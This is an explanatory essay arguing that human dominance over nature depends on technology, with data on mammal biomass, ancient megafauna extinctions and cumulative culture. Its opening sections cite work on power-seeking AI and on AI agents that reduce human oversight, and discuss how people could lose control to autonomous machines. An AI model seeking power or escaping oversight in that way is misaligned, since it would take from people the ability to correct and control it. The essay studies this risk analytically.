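# Human dominance over nature as a product of technology, and what follows if technology becomes autonomous

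## The claim and the argument in outline

Human dominance over nature means that people take a large share of the Earth's living matter, land and energy, and have the power to decide the fate of other species. This dominance is recent. For most of their history, humans were a minor part of the living world. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) puts the human population 10,000 years ago, when people still lived by hunting and gathering, at about 5 million. There are now more than eight billion people, and together with their livestock they outweigh all wild mammals many times over.

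Writers have long credited technology with both humanity's rise to dominance over nature and the economic growth that came with it. If they are right, both depend on something people made, and both could change if technology changed in character. This possibility had little practical importance for a long time, because a tool does nothing until somebody uses it. Companies now build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that take many actions in a row without a person choosing each one, so the old explanation of human dominance has become part of an argument that humans could lose it.

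### The six steps

1. Humans dominate other species.
2. They do so through technology, more than through their bodies or the minds of individual people.
3. Economic growth depends on technology too.
4. Technology has so far been a tool that people direct.
5. Machines that act as agents would end that condition.
6. People could then lose the dominance that technology gave them.

Steps 1 to 3 concern the past and present. Step 4 interprets the same history, and step 5 depends on that interpretation, because machines cannot end human direction of technology if people never really directed it. Step 6 is about what could happen, and someone who accepts the other five steps may still think it unlikely.

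Step 6 follows even without step 3. Growth matters to the argument because it extends what is at stake from other species to people's incomes, and because it gives companies and governments a reason to build the machines in step 5.

Step 2 matters more to the argument, though less than it first seems. If it is false, and humans dominate simply because each of them is cleverer than any other animal, machines cleverer than people would still be a worry, and for a more direct reason. But the step affects what to watch for. If cleverness explains dominance, the danger begins when a machine can out-think a person, whereas if technology explains it, the danger lies in machines that can use the common stock of tools and knowledge, add to it and keep hold of it. A brilliant machine cut off from that stock would be in roughly the position of a brilliant castaway. The philosopher Carlsmith (2021),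 in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that a single human, alone and untaught, would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. But artificial agents could also form groups and make technology, and Carlsmith counts their skill at this among the main things that would make them formidable.

### Technology, dominance, growth and agency

In this argument, technology means tools together with the knowledge of how to make and use them, passed on between people. A fishing net is technology, and so is knowing how to tie the knots, once one person has taught it to another. Bostrom uses a much wider sense, "the sum total of instrumentally useful culturally-transmissible information", which includes language, double-entry bookkeeping and the rules of procedure for meetings. If everything useful that people learn from one another counts as technology, step 2 is nearly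 true by definition, because the only other possible explanations for human dominance are muscle and inborn intelligence. In the narrower sense, law, trade and large-scale cooperation are separate possible explanations, so step 2 could be wrong.

In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Winner (1977) traced how the meaning of "technology" broadened. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, people mostly talked about machines, crafts and factories, and kept "technology" for the practical arts or the study of them. By the 1970s the word covered so much that Winner thought it was in danger of meaning nothing. He divided what it covered into apparatus (physical devices), technique (skills and methods), organization (factories, bureaucracies, armies) and network (large systems that link people and apparatus over distance). The narrower sense includes apparatus and technique but treats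 organization as something separate that technology works with.

Dominance is different from control, though the two are easy to confuse. To control something is to be able to steer it towards what one intends and to stop or correct it, and dominance requires neither ability. People have warmed the atmosphere of the whole planet, which no other animal could do, but nobody set out to do it. Humans could therefore dominate nature thoroughly and control it badly, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

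Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that most writing about "losing control" of AI never defines control. They propose that people are in control when they can choose goals that they could plausibly reach and that would not come about anyway, and then reach those goals reliably. On this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, or a fair lottery, because a player can win but not reliably. Technology can enlarge the range of things people are able to control. A Moon landing, for example, was not a plausible goal for most of history but had become one by the middle of the twentieth century.

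Chin and colleagues also distinguish control over an AI system from control over what people care about, such as a reliable supply of food. In their example, a farmer who cannot cook goes hungry despite a good harvest. Similarly, people might control every machine and still fail to get what they want. Enough disruption could also make people lose control without any machine gaining it. This matters for step 6, because human dominance could end without passing to anything else.

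A growth regime is a long period in which the growth of population, income and technology follows one stable pattern. In a Malthusian economy, named after the English economist Thomas Malthus, a better plough allows more children to survive, and the larger population consumes the gain, so income per person stays near subsistence. In the modern regime, income per person keeps rising. When the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025) awarded the economics prize in memory of Alfred Nobel for work on growth through innovation, it described the last two centuries as the first in history with sustained economic growth.

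Bostrom explains the difference in a shorter essay with the same title and year. Average income can rise in the long run only if the economy grows faster than the population. He gives rates of about 3 per cent a year for the world economy and just over 1 per cent for population, so income per person grows at just under 2 per cent, enough to double in roughly 35 years. If the population had also grown at 3 per cent, the same economic growth would have left average income unchanged. Step 3 covers both cases because technology drives growth in either regime, and the regime determines whether that growth leads to more people or higher average income.

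A tool acts only as a person directs and has no goal of its own. An agent chooses its own steps towards a goal over many actions. Carlsmith's example of agency is a traveller who wants to get to New York, and so buys a flight, double-checks when it leaves and wakes early to pack. A paper timetable is a tool for that traveller. A program that was told "get me to New York by Friday" and did the searching, buying and rebooking itself would be an agent, even though a person gave it the goal. An agent need not be conscious. Chin and colleagues are willing to treat a company or an AI system as something that sets goals if it behaves in a sufficiently goal-directed way, whether or not it feels anything.

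The change is already under way in commercial software. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said in 2026 that with a chatbot "the human is in the loop", whereas agents can work on a problem "for hours, days". He concluded that more autonomy means less oversight. But a person may still approve every tenth action, or only the expensive ones, and step 5 is vague about how autonomous a machine must be before it stops counting as a tool.

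### Three meanings of "contingent"

People often summarize the argument by saying that human dominance is contingent on technology. "Contingent" can mean three things here, and switching between them causes much confusion.

Human dominance might never have arisen. The philosopher of biology John Beatty calls an event "contingent per se" when it might not have happened, or might have happened differently (Ereshefsky and Turner 2019, *Historicity and Explanation*). The best-known illustration is the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's thought experiment of rewinding the tape of life and letting it run again. One of Gould's cases, which Beatty discusses in *Replaying Life's Tape*, is *Pikaia*, a small sea creature and the first known member of the chordates, the group that includes all vertebrates. If *Pikaia* had died out when many animal forms disappeared in the Cambrian period, there might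 have been no vertebrates and so no humans. Bostrom likewise allows that in a re-run of economic history the Industrial Revolution might have come at another time and place, or not at all. Contingency in this sense bears on steps 1 to 3 when they are read as historical claims.

Human dominance is also "contingent upon" earlier events, in Beatty's sense that it would not have followed without them. Such dependence comes in degrees. Ereshefsky and Turner give an example in the style of the philosopher Eric Desjardins, in which an outcome requires history to take a particular branch at each of two forks. If each branch has a probability of 0.5, the outcome has a probability of 0.25. If the probability at the earlier fork is only 0.2, the probability of the outcome falls to 0.1.

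But a fire needs a match only to start, while it needs oxygen for as long as it burns. Beatty's phrase fits the first kind of dependence, and the argument about technology requires the second. If humans owed their position to some Stone Age invention that nobody uses any more, nothing would follow about the future. A good deal follows if eight billion people need fertiliser, pumps and power stations to be working this week. Steps 2 and 3 therefore support step 6 only if they are true as claims about what sustains dominance and growth now.

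Finally, people can lose their dominance, which is the meaning in step 6. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) gives a way to separate this from the question of origins. It defines the persistence, T, of a feature of the world as the length of time the feature lasts. If an event adds ΔT to that time, the feature's contingency on the event is ΔT/T. For example, a feature that lasts four periods with the event and would have lasted two without it has a persistence of 4 and a contingency of 1/2. If the feature would never have existed without the event, its contingency is 1, however long it lasts.

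Accidental outcomes can therefore last. The order of letters on a typewriter keyboard could easily have been different, and it has outlived the typewriter. Inevitable outcomes can also be temporary, since snow in a cold country is almost certain to fall and quite certain to melt. Proving that the Industrial Revolution was an accident would not show that its results are fragile, nor would proving that human dominance was bound to come show that it is safe. The argument's conclusion requires continuing dependence and the possibility of loss, but it does not require the Industrial Revolution to have been an accident.

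### Two meanings of "autonomous"

An autonomous machine acts without step-by-step human direction, as a driverless train or the travel program described above does. The phrase "autonomous technology" refers to technology as a whole and means that it develops by its own logic whatever people choose. Winner used the phrase for every version of the idea that technology has escaped human control. He took it most directly from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul and connected it with Immanuel Kant, for whom an autonomous will follows laws it gives itself and a heteronomous will obeys laws from outside. The outside law that ought to govern technology is presumably human will, so to call technology autonomous is to deny that human will governs it. Ellul accepted the consequence, writing that "there can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy."

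Winner concedes that the idea of autonomous technology looks bizarre at first, but it need not involve machines with minds. He quotes the physicist Werner Heisenberg on how nations that combined science with technical skill became so strong that nations without that tradition had to do the same. Each government in this account makes its own decisions, but none chooses the overall direction of technology.

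Either kind of autonomy can exist without the other. The nations Heisenberg described were caught up in a process that involved no self-directing machines, and a city that runs driverless trains can still vote to scrap them. Step 5 is about autonomous machines. The idea of technology as a force that nobody steers bears on step 4. If Ellul was right that technology is such a force, then step 4 is false, people lost control some time ago, and AI agents would only make that loss worse. The two kinds could also combine, if competition pushed companies and states to build autonomous machines that none of them would have chosen to build alone.

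### Who disputes which step

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) objects to step 1 on the grounds that people rank species by criteria that favour humans. Klotz argues that, judged by how long they have existed, horseshoe crabs, at more than 450 million years, do far better than humans, at about 300,000.

Step 2 has the most opponents. The AI researchers Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, and Stuart Russell, quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, both credit human dominance to intelligence. Ngo (2020) does too in *AGI safety from first principles*, which makes the "second species" argument that more capable AIs could leave humanity only the second most powerful species on Earth.

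The dispute over step 3 is mostly about the pattern of economic growth over time. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel rejects the view that the growth rate has risen in proportion to the size of the economy.

Ellul is the chief opponent of step 4. The industrial economist Seymour Melman, whom Winner quotes, defends it most pointedly: "Men may be captives, but only of other men."

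On step 5, Chin and colleagues doubt that the arrival of agents is the dividing line. They think people can keep what they care about without directly controlling AI systems, and can lose it to systems far short of superintelligence.

On step 6, Carlsmith takes the danger seriously but notes that people can shape much of how they build machines, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. Expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control varies widely, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

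## How far humans dominate nature, and where they do not

Most measurements of human dominance start with biomass, the total mass of a group of living things. Ecologists use it because a head count counts an elephant and a mouse equally, and because a list of extinct species does not show declines in species that survive. Since the 1850s, only about 2 per cent of marine mammal species have died out, but the total biomass of marine mammals has fallen by about 70 per cent.

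### Weighing the world's mammals

Both figures come from *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025). A team led by Lior Greenspoon of the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel estimated the total mass of wild mammals, domesticated mammals and people over 170 years. In the 1850s wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals combined. People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. Wild mammals are down to about 60 million tonnes, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), though the study's abstract gives the loss only as more than half.

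The breakdown below is in millions of tonnes. It combines the institute's figures with those Pinnock (2025) took from the same study in *New research highlights dramatic decline in global biomass of wild mammals*. The estimates are rounded, so the parts do not add up exactly.

| | 1850s | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Wild land mammals | 50 | 20 |
| Wild marine mammals | 130 | 40 |
| People | 50 | 420 |
| People and domesticated mammals together | 200 | 1,100 |

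In the 1850s, wild mammals weighed about as much in total as people and their domestic animals, but only because of whales. Most of the wild mammal mass was in the sea. On land, people and their animals already outweighed wild mammals by about four to one, and the ratio is now more than fifty to one.

The human figures are the easiest to produce. There are nearly seven times as many people now as the 1.2 billion or so in 1850, and the average body is about 30 per cent heavier, which together account for the rise in total human mass from 50 to 420 million tonnes. In Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), Hannah Ritchie and Fiona Spooner explain how researchers estimate the present-day figures for other animals. For livestock, researchers multiply United Nations counts by average weights for each region. For wild land mammals, they have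 worldwide population reports for only about 6 per cent of species and estimate the rest with a statistical model, but that 6 per cent makes up most of the mass.

The figures for 1850 are much less certain. Greenspoon's team had historical counts for just 37 large land species out of about 6,400. Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025) notes that the team assumed that species without records had kept the same mass since 1850. The true decline on land may therefore be steeper than the table shows. For whales and seals, the team used a model that combines population estimates with catch records.

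Even the present-day count is disputed. The ecologist Luca Santini and two colleagues multiplied locally measured population densities by the size of each species' range, and got 55 million tonnes for 158 land species alone. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) answered in *Reply to Santini et al.* that researchers tend to study animals where they are plentiful, so the measured densities are higher than average. By Santini's method, eastern grey kangaroos would outnumber people in Australia by 20 to 1. The reply is persuasive on the kangaroos, but the estimates remain uncertain, and Greenspoon and colleagues allow for a twofold error in either direction for each species they have counts for. The main finding would hold even if wild land mammals weighed 55 million tonnes, because wild mammals on land and at sea would still make up less than a tenth of the total mass of mammals.

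The comparison changes more if it starts before 1850. Ritchie and Spooner cite an estimate of about 120 million tonnes for land mammals 100,000 years ago, nearly all of them wild. By that estimate, people have multiplied the total mass of land mammals, chiefly by adding energy to the system through fertiliser, fossil fuels and more productive crops. Manzano, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*, think the prehistoric figure is far too low. They extrapolated from the herds that well-stocked grazing land supports today and got about 700 million tonnes of plant-eaters, close to another group's estimate of about 800 million from methane trapped in ancient ice. If they are right, modern livestock outweigh the old wild herds only modestly, and people have added less to the total mass of mammals, but destroyed far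 more of the wild ones, than the lower estimate implies.

### How far people move

*Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2025) uses a different measure, the mass of each group of animals multiplied by the distance it travels in a year. Wild land mammals other than bats, for example, weigh about 0.02 billion tonnes in total and travel about 4 kilometres a day on average, which comes to about 30 billion tonne-kilometres a year.

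The same calculation for people gives about 4,000 billion tonne-kilometres, over 40 times the best estimate for all wild land mammals, birds, insects and other land arthropods combined. The animal figures are uncertain, partly because few researchers have tracked small animals, so Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated the highest animal total they thought possible. The human total was still about six times larger. Human walking alone comes to about 600 billion tonne-kilometres, which is probably more than the total for all wild land animals, though less than their upper estimate.

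Human movement, measured as body mass multiplied by distance traveled, has grown about 40-fold since 1850. People's total mass has grown about eightfold, so the average kilogram of person now travels about five times as far in a year. Nearly all human movement was on foot in 1850. Walking now makes up about a seventh of it, and cars and motorcycles about two-thirds.

This is an odd way to compare species, because a passenger asleep on an aeroplane counts as much as somebody who walks the same distance. Rosenberg and colleagues also accept that the measure does not directly capture what moving animals do for ecosystems, such as spreading nutrients. But it does reflect the role of engines in human movement. Human transport uses about 300 times as much energy as land vertebrates use to move themselves.

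The movement of marine animals totals about 30,000 billion tonne-kilometres a year, some seven times the human total, and fish use about as much energy to move as all human transport does. The marine total was about 80,000 billion in 1850, and fishing and whaling account for most of the fall.

Comparing people with other mammals also exaggerates human dominance. Wild land animals, most of them tiny invertebrates, outweigh people about tenfold, and bacteria and similar microbes outweigh people more than 400-fold. Human dominance of the land surface is clearer. According to *Circling the drain*, people have altered 70 per cent of the land that could support plants, and the mass of land vegetation has roughly halved since farming began.

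### The lost giants

Since about 50,000 years ago, most of the largest land animal species have died out. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, count 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more, of which 11 survive. Australia and New Guinea lost most of their large animals between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago, and losses in the Americas began some 20,000 to 15,000 years ago. If hunters caused these extinctions, people were able to wipe out other species long before farming began, about 11,500 years ago.

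Svenning and colleagues blame people for the extinctions of large animals. Their best argument is that the climate had swung between glacial and warmer periods many times before, sometimes more severely than in the last cycle, without selectively killing off large animals. Elephants and their relatives had lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million before they disappeared from both. The losses were heaviest where no earlier human species had lived and lightest in Africa and southern Asia, where animals had evolved alongside people. Large animals also breed slowly, so hunters could have gradually wiped them out without killing many in any one year.

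The fossil record is patchy, but the DNA of living animals provides separate evidence of past population sizes. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (Bergman et al., 2023) reconstructs these sizes for 139 living species of large mammals. More than 90 per cent of the species had declined sharply, and the declines matched the spread of modern humans better than they matched changes in the climate.

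The archaeologists Ben Potter, James Chatters and their team studied animal bones from 50 sites between Alaska and South America (McMaster University, *First Americans hunted largest game through Western Hemisphere, researchers find*, 2026). They concluded that early Americans got 83 to 88 per cent of their food from the biggest plant-eaters, such as mammoths and giant ground sloths, even though rabbits and mice were far more common. The extinctions spread south after people did: mammoths and horses had gone from Alaska by about 13,300 years ago, while ground sloths in South America lasted until about 11,600 years ago. Potter calls the case that hunting caused the extinctions circumstantial but strong, and thinks that a changing climate made the animals more vulnerable.

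The main evidence against a human cause for the decline of large animals comes from North America. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a stand-in for human and animal populations. Because radiocarbon dates are imprecise, they generated many possible sequences that fitted the dates and tested each against human numbers and temperatures recorded in Greenland ice. They found no detectable effect of human numbers, but there were fewer large animals in colder periods.

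In *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes* (2018), Broughton and Weitzel had already used the same dates with a simpler method, and linked three cases to hunting and five to climate. Other researchers have since disputed whether dated remains can be used to estimate population size, and Stewart and colleagues defended their approach in 2022. Their finding about people is weaker than it looks, because a few skilled hunters could do great damage without leaving many campsites. Their finding about cold is also open to question, because spores of dung fungi, a rough measure of how many large plant-eaters there were, declined in eastern North America before the main cold spell at the end of the Ice Age began.

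Australia is the hardest case for the hunting explanation. Archaeologists have found no kill sites there, and the best physical evidence of butchery was a cut on the leg bone of an extinct kangaroo. Archer, Akerman and colleagues (2025), in *Australia's First Peoples*, scanned the bone and found that the cut had opened a crack running between splits that form only as bone dries. The splits were already there, so somebody cut the bone long after the animal died, and probably after it had become a fossil. Archer had helped make the original butchery claim, which gives the retraction some weight. The finding removes a piece of evidence for hunting, but it does not show that nobody hunted.

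The evidence favours people as a decisive cause of the ancient extinctions worldwide, though the relative roles of hunting and climate in North America remain unsettled. Cardini (2025), in *Destructive by nature?*, points out that people would still bear responsibility if they had tipped the balance for animals already struggling with a changing climate, since most such animals had survived earlier changes. Cardini also rejects the idea that ancient extinctions would prove people destructive by nature, because culture can change much faster than genes.

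If climate was the main cause of the extinctions on the continents, human power over other species began later, and the first species it clearly wiped out lived on islands. New Zealand lost its largest animals only about 600 years ago. If hunting was the main cause, that power is tens of thousands of years old, and people gained it with spears, fire and skills developed over generations. Either way, humans made up little of the living world. Five million hunter-gatherers at 50 kilograms each weigh 250,000 tonnes, less than a third of 1 per cent of the mass of wild land mammals 10,000 years ago.

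### Dominance without control

People control cattle fairly well, deciding how many there are, where they live and when they die. With whales, people have found it easier to stop the harm than to undo it. The International Whaling Commission's ban on commercial whaling took effect in 1986 and largely stopped the killing, but some 40 years later the total mass of marine mammals is still only about 30 per cent of what it was in 1850.

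Some wild species do well around people whether or not anyone wants them to. Svenning and colleagues report that red deer and wild boar have each increased by more than 300 per cent in Europe since the early 1960s, and that people complain of too many deer in some regions and too many kangaroos in Australia. Wild boar have benefited from the loss of wolves, according to Scientific American's *All of Humanity Weighs Six Times as Much as All Wild Mammals*. People who killed wolves to protect their sheep did not intend this. This is the mildest example of lost control, since people could probably exterminate deer from most places if they were ruthless enough. They find it harder to keep deer numbers at a level that farmers, hunters and conservationists would all accept.

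Disease organisms are harder to control, and human success has made some of them more dangerous. *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene* (Waring, Wood and Szathmáry, 2024) estimates that the largest city held about 1,000 people around 10,000 years ago and holds about 25 million now. Crowding and fast travel allow a new infection to reach every continent within weeks, as the virus that causes COVID-19 did in 2020. Scientists had vaccines against it within a year, but it still circulates. A campaign aimed at a single virus did eradicate smallpox, as the World Health Organization declared in 1980.

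Climate change is the clearest case of dominance without control, because people have known for decades that burning fossil fuels warms the planet and have kept burning them. Each power company controls its own furnaces, but no one controls total emissions. Billions of people can dominate nature by acting separately, but controlling their combined effect requires a person or institution able to act on the whole.

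Waring and colleagues propose that control lags behind because groups first find new ways to extract resources, grow larger as a result, and only then develop rules to manage the damage. Air-quality laws cannot cover a continent until some society governs it, and no society governs the atmosphere. Waring and colleagues doubt that global rules will evolve in the usual way, with better-organized groups outcompeting others, because the world population has no rivals. The whaling ban counts against a strict version of this theory, since governments agreed to it without a world state. But the ban required only one industry to stop, whereas cutting carbon dioxide means changing how nearly everyone gets energy.

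### How old each kind of dominance is

The power to wipe out other species is the oldest kind of human dominance, going back at least several centuries on islands and probably tens of thousands of years on the continents. People and their animals came to outweigh wild land mammals later, some time between the beginning of farming and 1850. They have outweighed all wild mammals, including whales, by a wide margin only since 1850, and human movement has grown 40-fold since then.

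People have never had general control over nature. They can manage a herd, ban a harpoon or eradicate a virus, but they have no comparable control over the climate or most of the organisms that live among them.

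## How accumulated technology made humans dominant

People have no claws and little strength for their size, yet they and their animals now far outweigh the world's wild mammals. One common explanation is cumulative culture, the building up of knowledge over generations beyond what any one person could have invented. Baskets, canoes and hafted spears, which have a separate point fixed to the shaft, came about in this way. *Insights into human evolution from 60 years of research on chimpanzees* credits such tools with letting hunter-gatherers spread into nearly every habitat on land while their bodies changed only modestly. In the Arctic, for example, people sewed coats instead of evolving thick fur as animals there did.

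### From a stone to a hammer

In cumulative culture, a person learns a skill from others, copies it well enough to keep what works, adds a small improvement and passes the result on to somebody who does the same. In The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?*, the anthropologist Eli Elster illustrates this with an imagined case that starts with a stone for cracking nuts.

Learning from others saves time. A child who watches adults crack nuts learns that a stone will open them, and roughly which stones work best, without having to discover either fact independently.

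For technology to accumulate, people must copy accurately enough for each learner to start where the last one stopped, and longer procedures require more accuracy. Suppose a learner gets each step of a ten-step procedure right nine times out of ten, and that the mistakes are independent. The learner then has about a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of getting the whole procedure right. If the learner gets 99 steps in 100 right, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. Having more learners also makes it more likely that a skill survives. If ten people each have a 35 per cent chance and learn independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99 per cent (1 − 0.65¹⁰). Small, isolated groups therefore lose skills more easily, which may be why people in Tasmania lost some of their tools.

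Improvement comes from trying variations and keeping those that work better. In Elster's example, a group can keep finding better stones until it reaches the limit of how hard and accurately a person can swing a rock in the fist. To get past that limit, somebody has to tie the stone to a stick, which adds leverage. As far as anyone knows, no chimpanzee has done this. Handles also improve throwing and cutting, so one invention makes others possible.

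Making a hammer takes knowledge of stone, wood and binding, so whoever passes it on has more to teach than before. Three people may have worked these out centuries apart, but a learner can pick up all three in a short time. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (Colagè and d'Errico, 2025) lists the ways an expert can help: tolerating a beginner's interference, providing chances to practise, pointing out what matters, reacting to mistakes or explaining things directly.

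Psychologists have reproduced parts of this cycle in the laboratory. *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* (2026) describes experiments in which people build a basket to carry rice or a wheel to roll down a track. Participants tend to adopt the designs that perform best, and the designs improve as one group of learners follows another. People need only see which design performs better; they don't have to understand why. Improvement is slower when results are noisy or delayed, as they often are with medicines. People who already know one solution explore less and may miss a better one, according to *Socially guided individual learning mitigates the double-edged sword of pedagogy* (2026).

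The philosopher Kim Sterelny thinks researchers exaggerate the role of copying, and gives more weight to what people work out for themselves in surroundings that earlier generations have shaped. Moore and Tennie (2025), in *Know-How Copying Is Fundamental to Human Culture*, agree that such learning matters but think Sterelny plays down copying too much. Knowledge can accumulate if either view is right.

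*Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben-Dor and Barkai, 2026) reports that the number of steps used to make stone tools stayed nearly flat until about 600,000 years ago and then rose. Stone blades later became smaller, and small blades are useful only as parts of tools with several components. The longest distances stone travelled from its source also grew about a hundredfold, to several hundred kilometres by the coldest part of the last ice age.

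Colagè and d'Errico reached a similar date by asking what a learner would have needed in order to pick up each of 103 Stone Age skills and customs. They concluded that by at least 600,000 years ago people were explaining things to one another, perhaps with both gestures and words. They accept that modern archaeologists may misjudge what ancient people found difficult to learn.

### The comparison of children and apes

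A small child should do better than an ape on every kind of problem if humans simply have more general intelligence, but mainly on social problems if humans have a special ability to learn from one another. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested these predictions on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, and 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school.

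Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. Ten were about the physical world, such as remembering where a reward was, judging which of two amounts was larger, or using a stick to reach something. Six were social, such as following another's gaze or solving a puzzle after watching somebody else solve it. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
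|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks, average** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick as a tool | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Judging which tool will work | 71 | 61 | 63 |
| **Social tasks, average** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' aims and attention | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The children beat the chimpanzees on five of the six social tasks and four of the ten physical ones. The chimpanzees beat the children on three physical tasks, including the use of the stick. Elster's statement that the children did better only at social learning simplifies these results.

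Social learning accounts for much of the children's lead over the chimpanzees on the social tasks. It makes up a third of the social average, although each participant had only three trials of it, and without it the lead falls from 38 percentage points to 20. Lucky guesses were also possible on 90 per cent of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, so an animal that understood nothing would still have scored fairly well on the physical tasks.

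Herrmann and colleagues offer another possible reading. The children did better on physical tasks that required them to infer a hidden cause, such as working out from a noise where a reward was. Perhaps humans are distinctive in understanding hidden causes generally, including other people's intentions. That would bring the result somewhat closer to an explanation based on intelligence.

In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) reviewed nine comparisons of this kind, including Herrmann's, and found the same flaws in each. The children and apes differed in their surroundings, their experience of similar tasks, how researchers had recruited them and how they were tested. In Herrmann's study they also differed in age, since the apes were between 3 and 21. Unlike most captive apes, children grow up among people who point at things all day. In an earlier pointing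 experiment, the two apes that had grown up in a human cultural environment did about as well as the children.

Small differences in procedure can produce what looks like a difference between species. Another team had found that about half the infants it tested pointed at an out-of-reach toy without moving closer, while apes always went as close as they could before gesturing. But the toy was less than 2 metres from the infants, and the apes' food was 6 metres away. When Leavens and colleagues offered food to 166 chimpanzees at roughly the infants' distance, about half of them signalled without moving closer.

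Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They noted that earlier studies had found no significant effect from using a human instead of an ape as the partner in these tasks, and that the children were shyer than the apes. The apes were therefore probably not ill at ease, but neither point addresses their upbringing. Bohn, Eckert and colleagues (2023) found in *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* that the conditions in which apes develop predict how well they do on cognitive tests.

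Results from other species cast doubt on the test. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave it to 18 monkeys, whose scores were largely comparable to those of apes. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports that another team gave it to 37 parrots, which often performed no better than chance but matched the chimpanzees on the social tasks. If animals that are mostly guessing can match chimpanzees, the social tasks may not measure what chimpanzees understand about one another.

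The difference in age matters most for the question of dominance, because dominance depends on adults. Adults are far better than chimpanzees at physical reasoning, but a test of two-year-olds cannot show whether adults owe this to a mature brain or to decades of learning from others. Tomasello and Moll (2010), in *The Gap is Social*, attribute most of the difference to learning, and suppose that a child raised alone on a desert island would think much as an ape does, which nobody can ethically test. The comparison is good evidence that small children learn from demonstrations far better than sanctuary apes do, but it shows little about how much of adult ability comes from culture.

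### Why human culture kept going

For cumulative culture to explain why humans alone became so dominant, other animals must lack it or have much less of it. They do have traditions. Archaeologists have found that chimpanzees were cracking nuts with stone hammers more than 4,000 years ago, according to *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* (2025). A tradition can last without improving, but some animal traditions do seem to improve. Homing pigeons learn routes from one another and make them more efficient. After people wiped out some populations of bighorn sheep in North America, conservationists brought in sheep from elsewhere. These sheep did not migrate at first, but over decades and generations their migrations grew longer and they became better at reaching fresh grass higher up.

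The 2025 review calls such evidence tentative. The case for chimpanzees is weaker still, because it rests on comparing groups that use simpler and more complex methods for the same task, such as extracting honey. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* points out that researchers infer that the complex method grew out of the simple one, but have not seen it happen. Still, few now deny that apes have culture of some kind. In a 2026 paper described in *The Ape Culture Wars Are Not Really About Apes*, the primatologists Ammie Kalan and Claudio Tennie treat the remaining dispute as being about what kind of culture apes have and how they pass it on.

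Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to humans, so neither is likely to explain human dominance. They considered seven other candidates and settled on open-endedness, the unlimited range of things that human culture can come to include. They compared human culture with animal cultures, epigenetic inheritance (in which offspring inherit changes in how active certain genes are, but not in the genes themselves) and parental effects (in which the parents' condition or behaviour shapes their offspring). All of these can build up over generations, but in other species they eventually reach a limit.

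Morgan suspects that the limit lies in how animals think. In ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?*, he gives the example of cooking breakfast, where getting out the pots, adding ingredients in the right order, cooking and serving are smaller goals within the larger one, each with its own steps. An animal that cannot plan in this nested way can perfect a simple technique but cannot combine techniques into longer ones, and so would never put a handle on its nut-cracking stone.

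Morgan's claim that human culture "never has to stop" goes further than the evidence, which is only that it has not stopped so far. Elster, who favours the hypothesis, concedes that researchers do not yet know how to measure open-endedness or whether it has limits. Until they can measure it, they cannot say how much more open-ended human culture is than chimpanzee culture.

Winters and Charbonneau (2026), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution*, agree that only human culture is open-ended but explain differently how that could arise. Their computer model represents a society's culture as a string of 0s and 1s, and the needs and problems it faces as another string. The culture's effectiveness is 1 minus the number of single changes needed to turn one string into the other, divided by the length of the longer string. For example, if the culture is 1000 and the problems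 are 1010, one change is needed, so the effectiveness is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. A society gets more resources from solving complex problems well, but a complex culture takes more resources to maintain. The society uses its resources to change both strings, which can become longer, shorter or just different.

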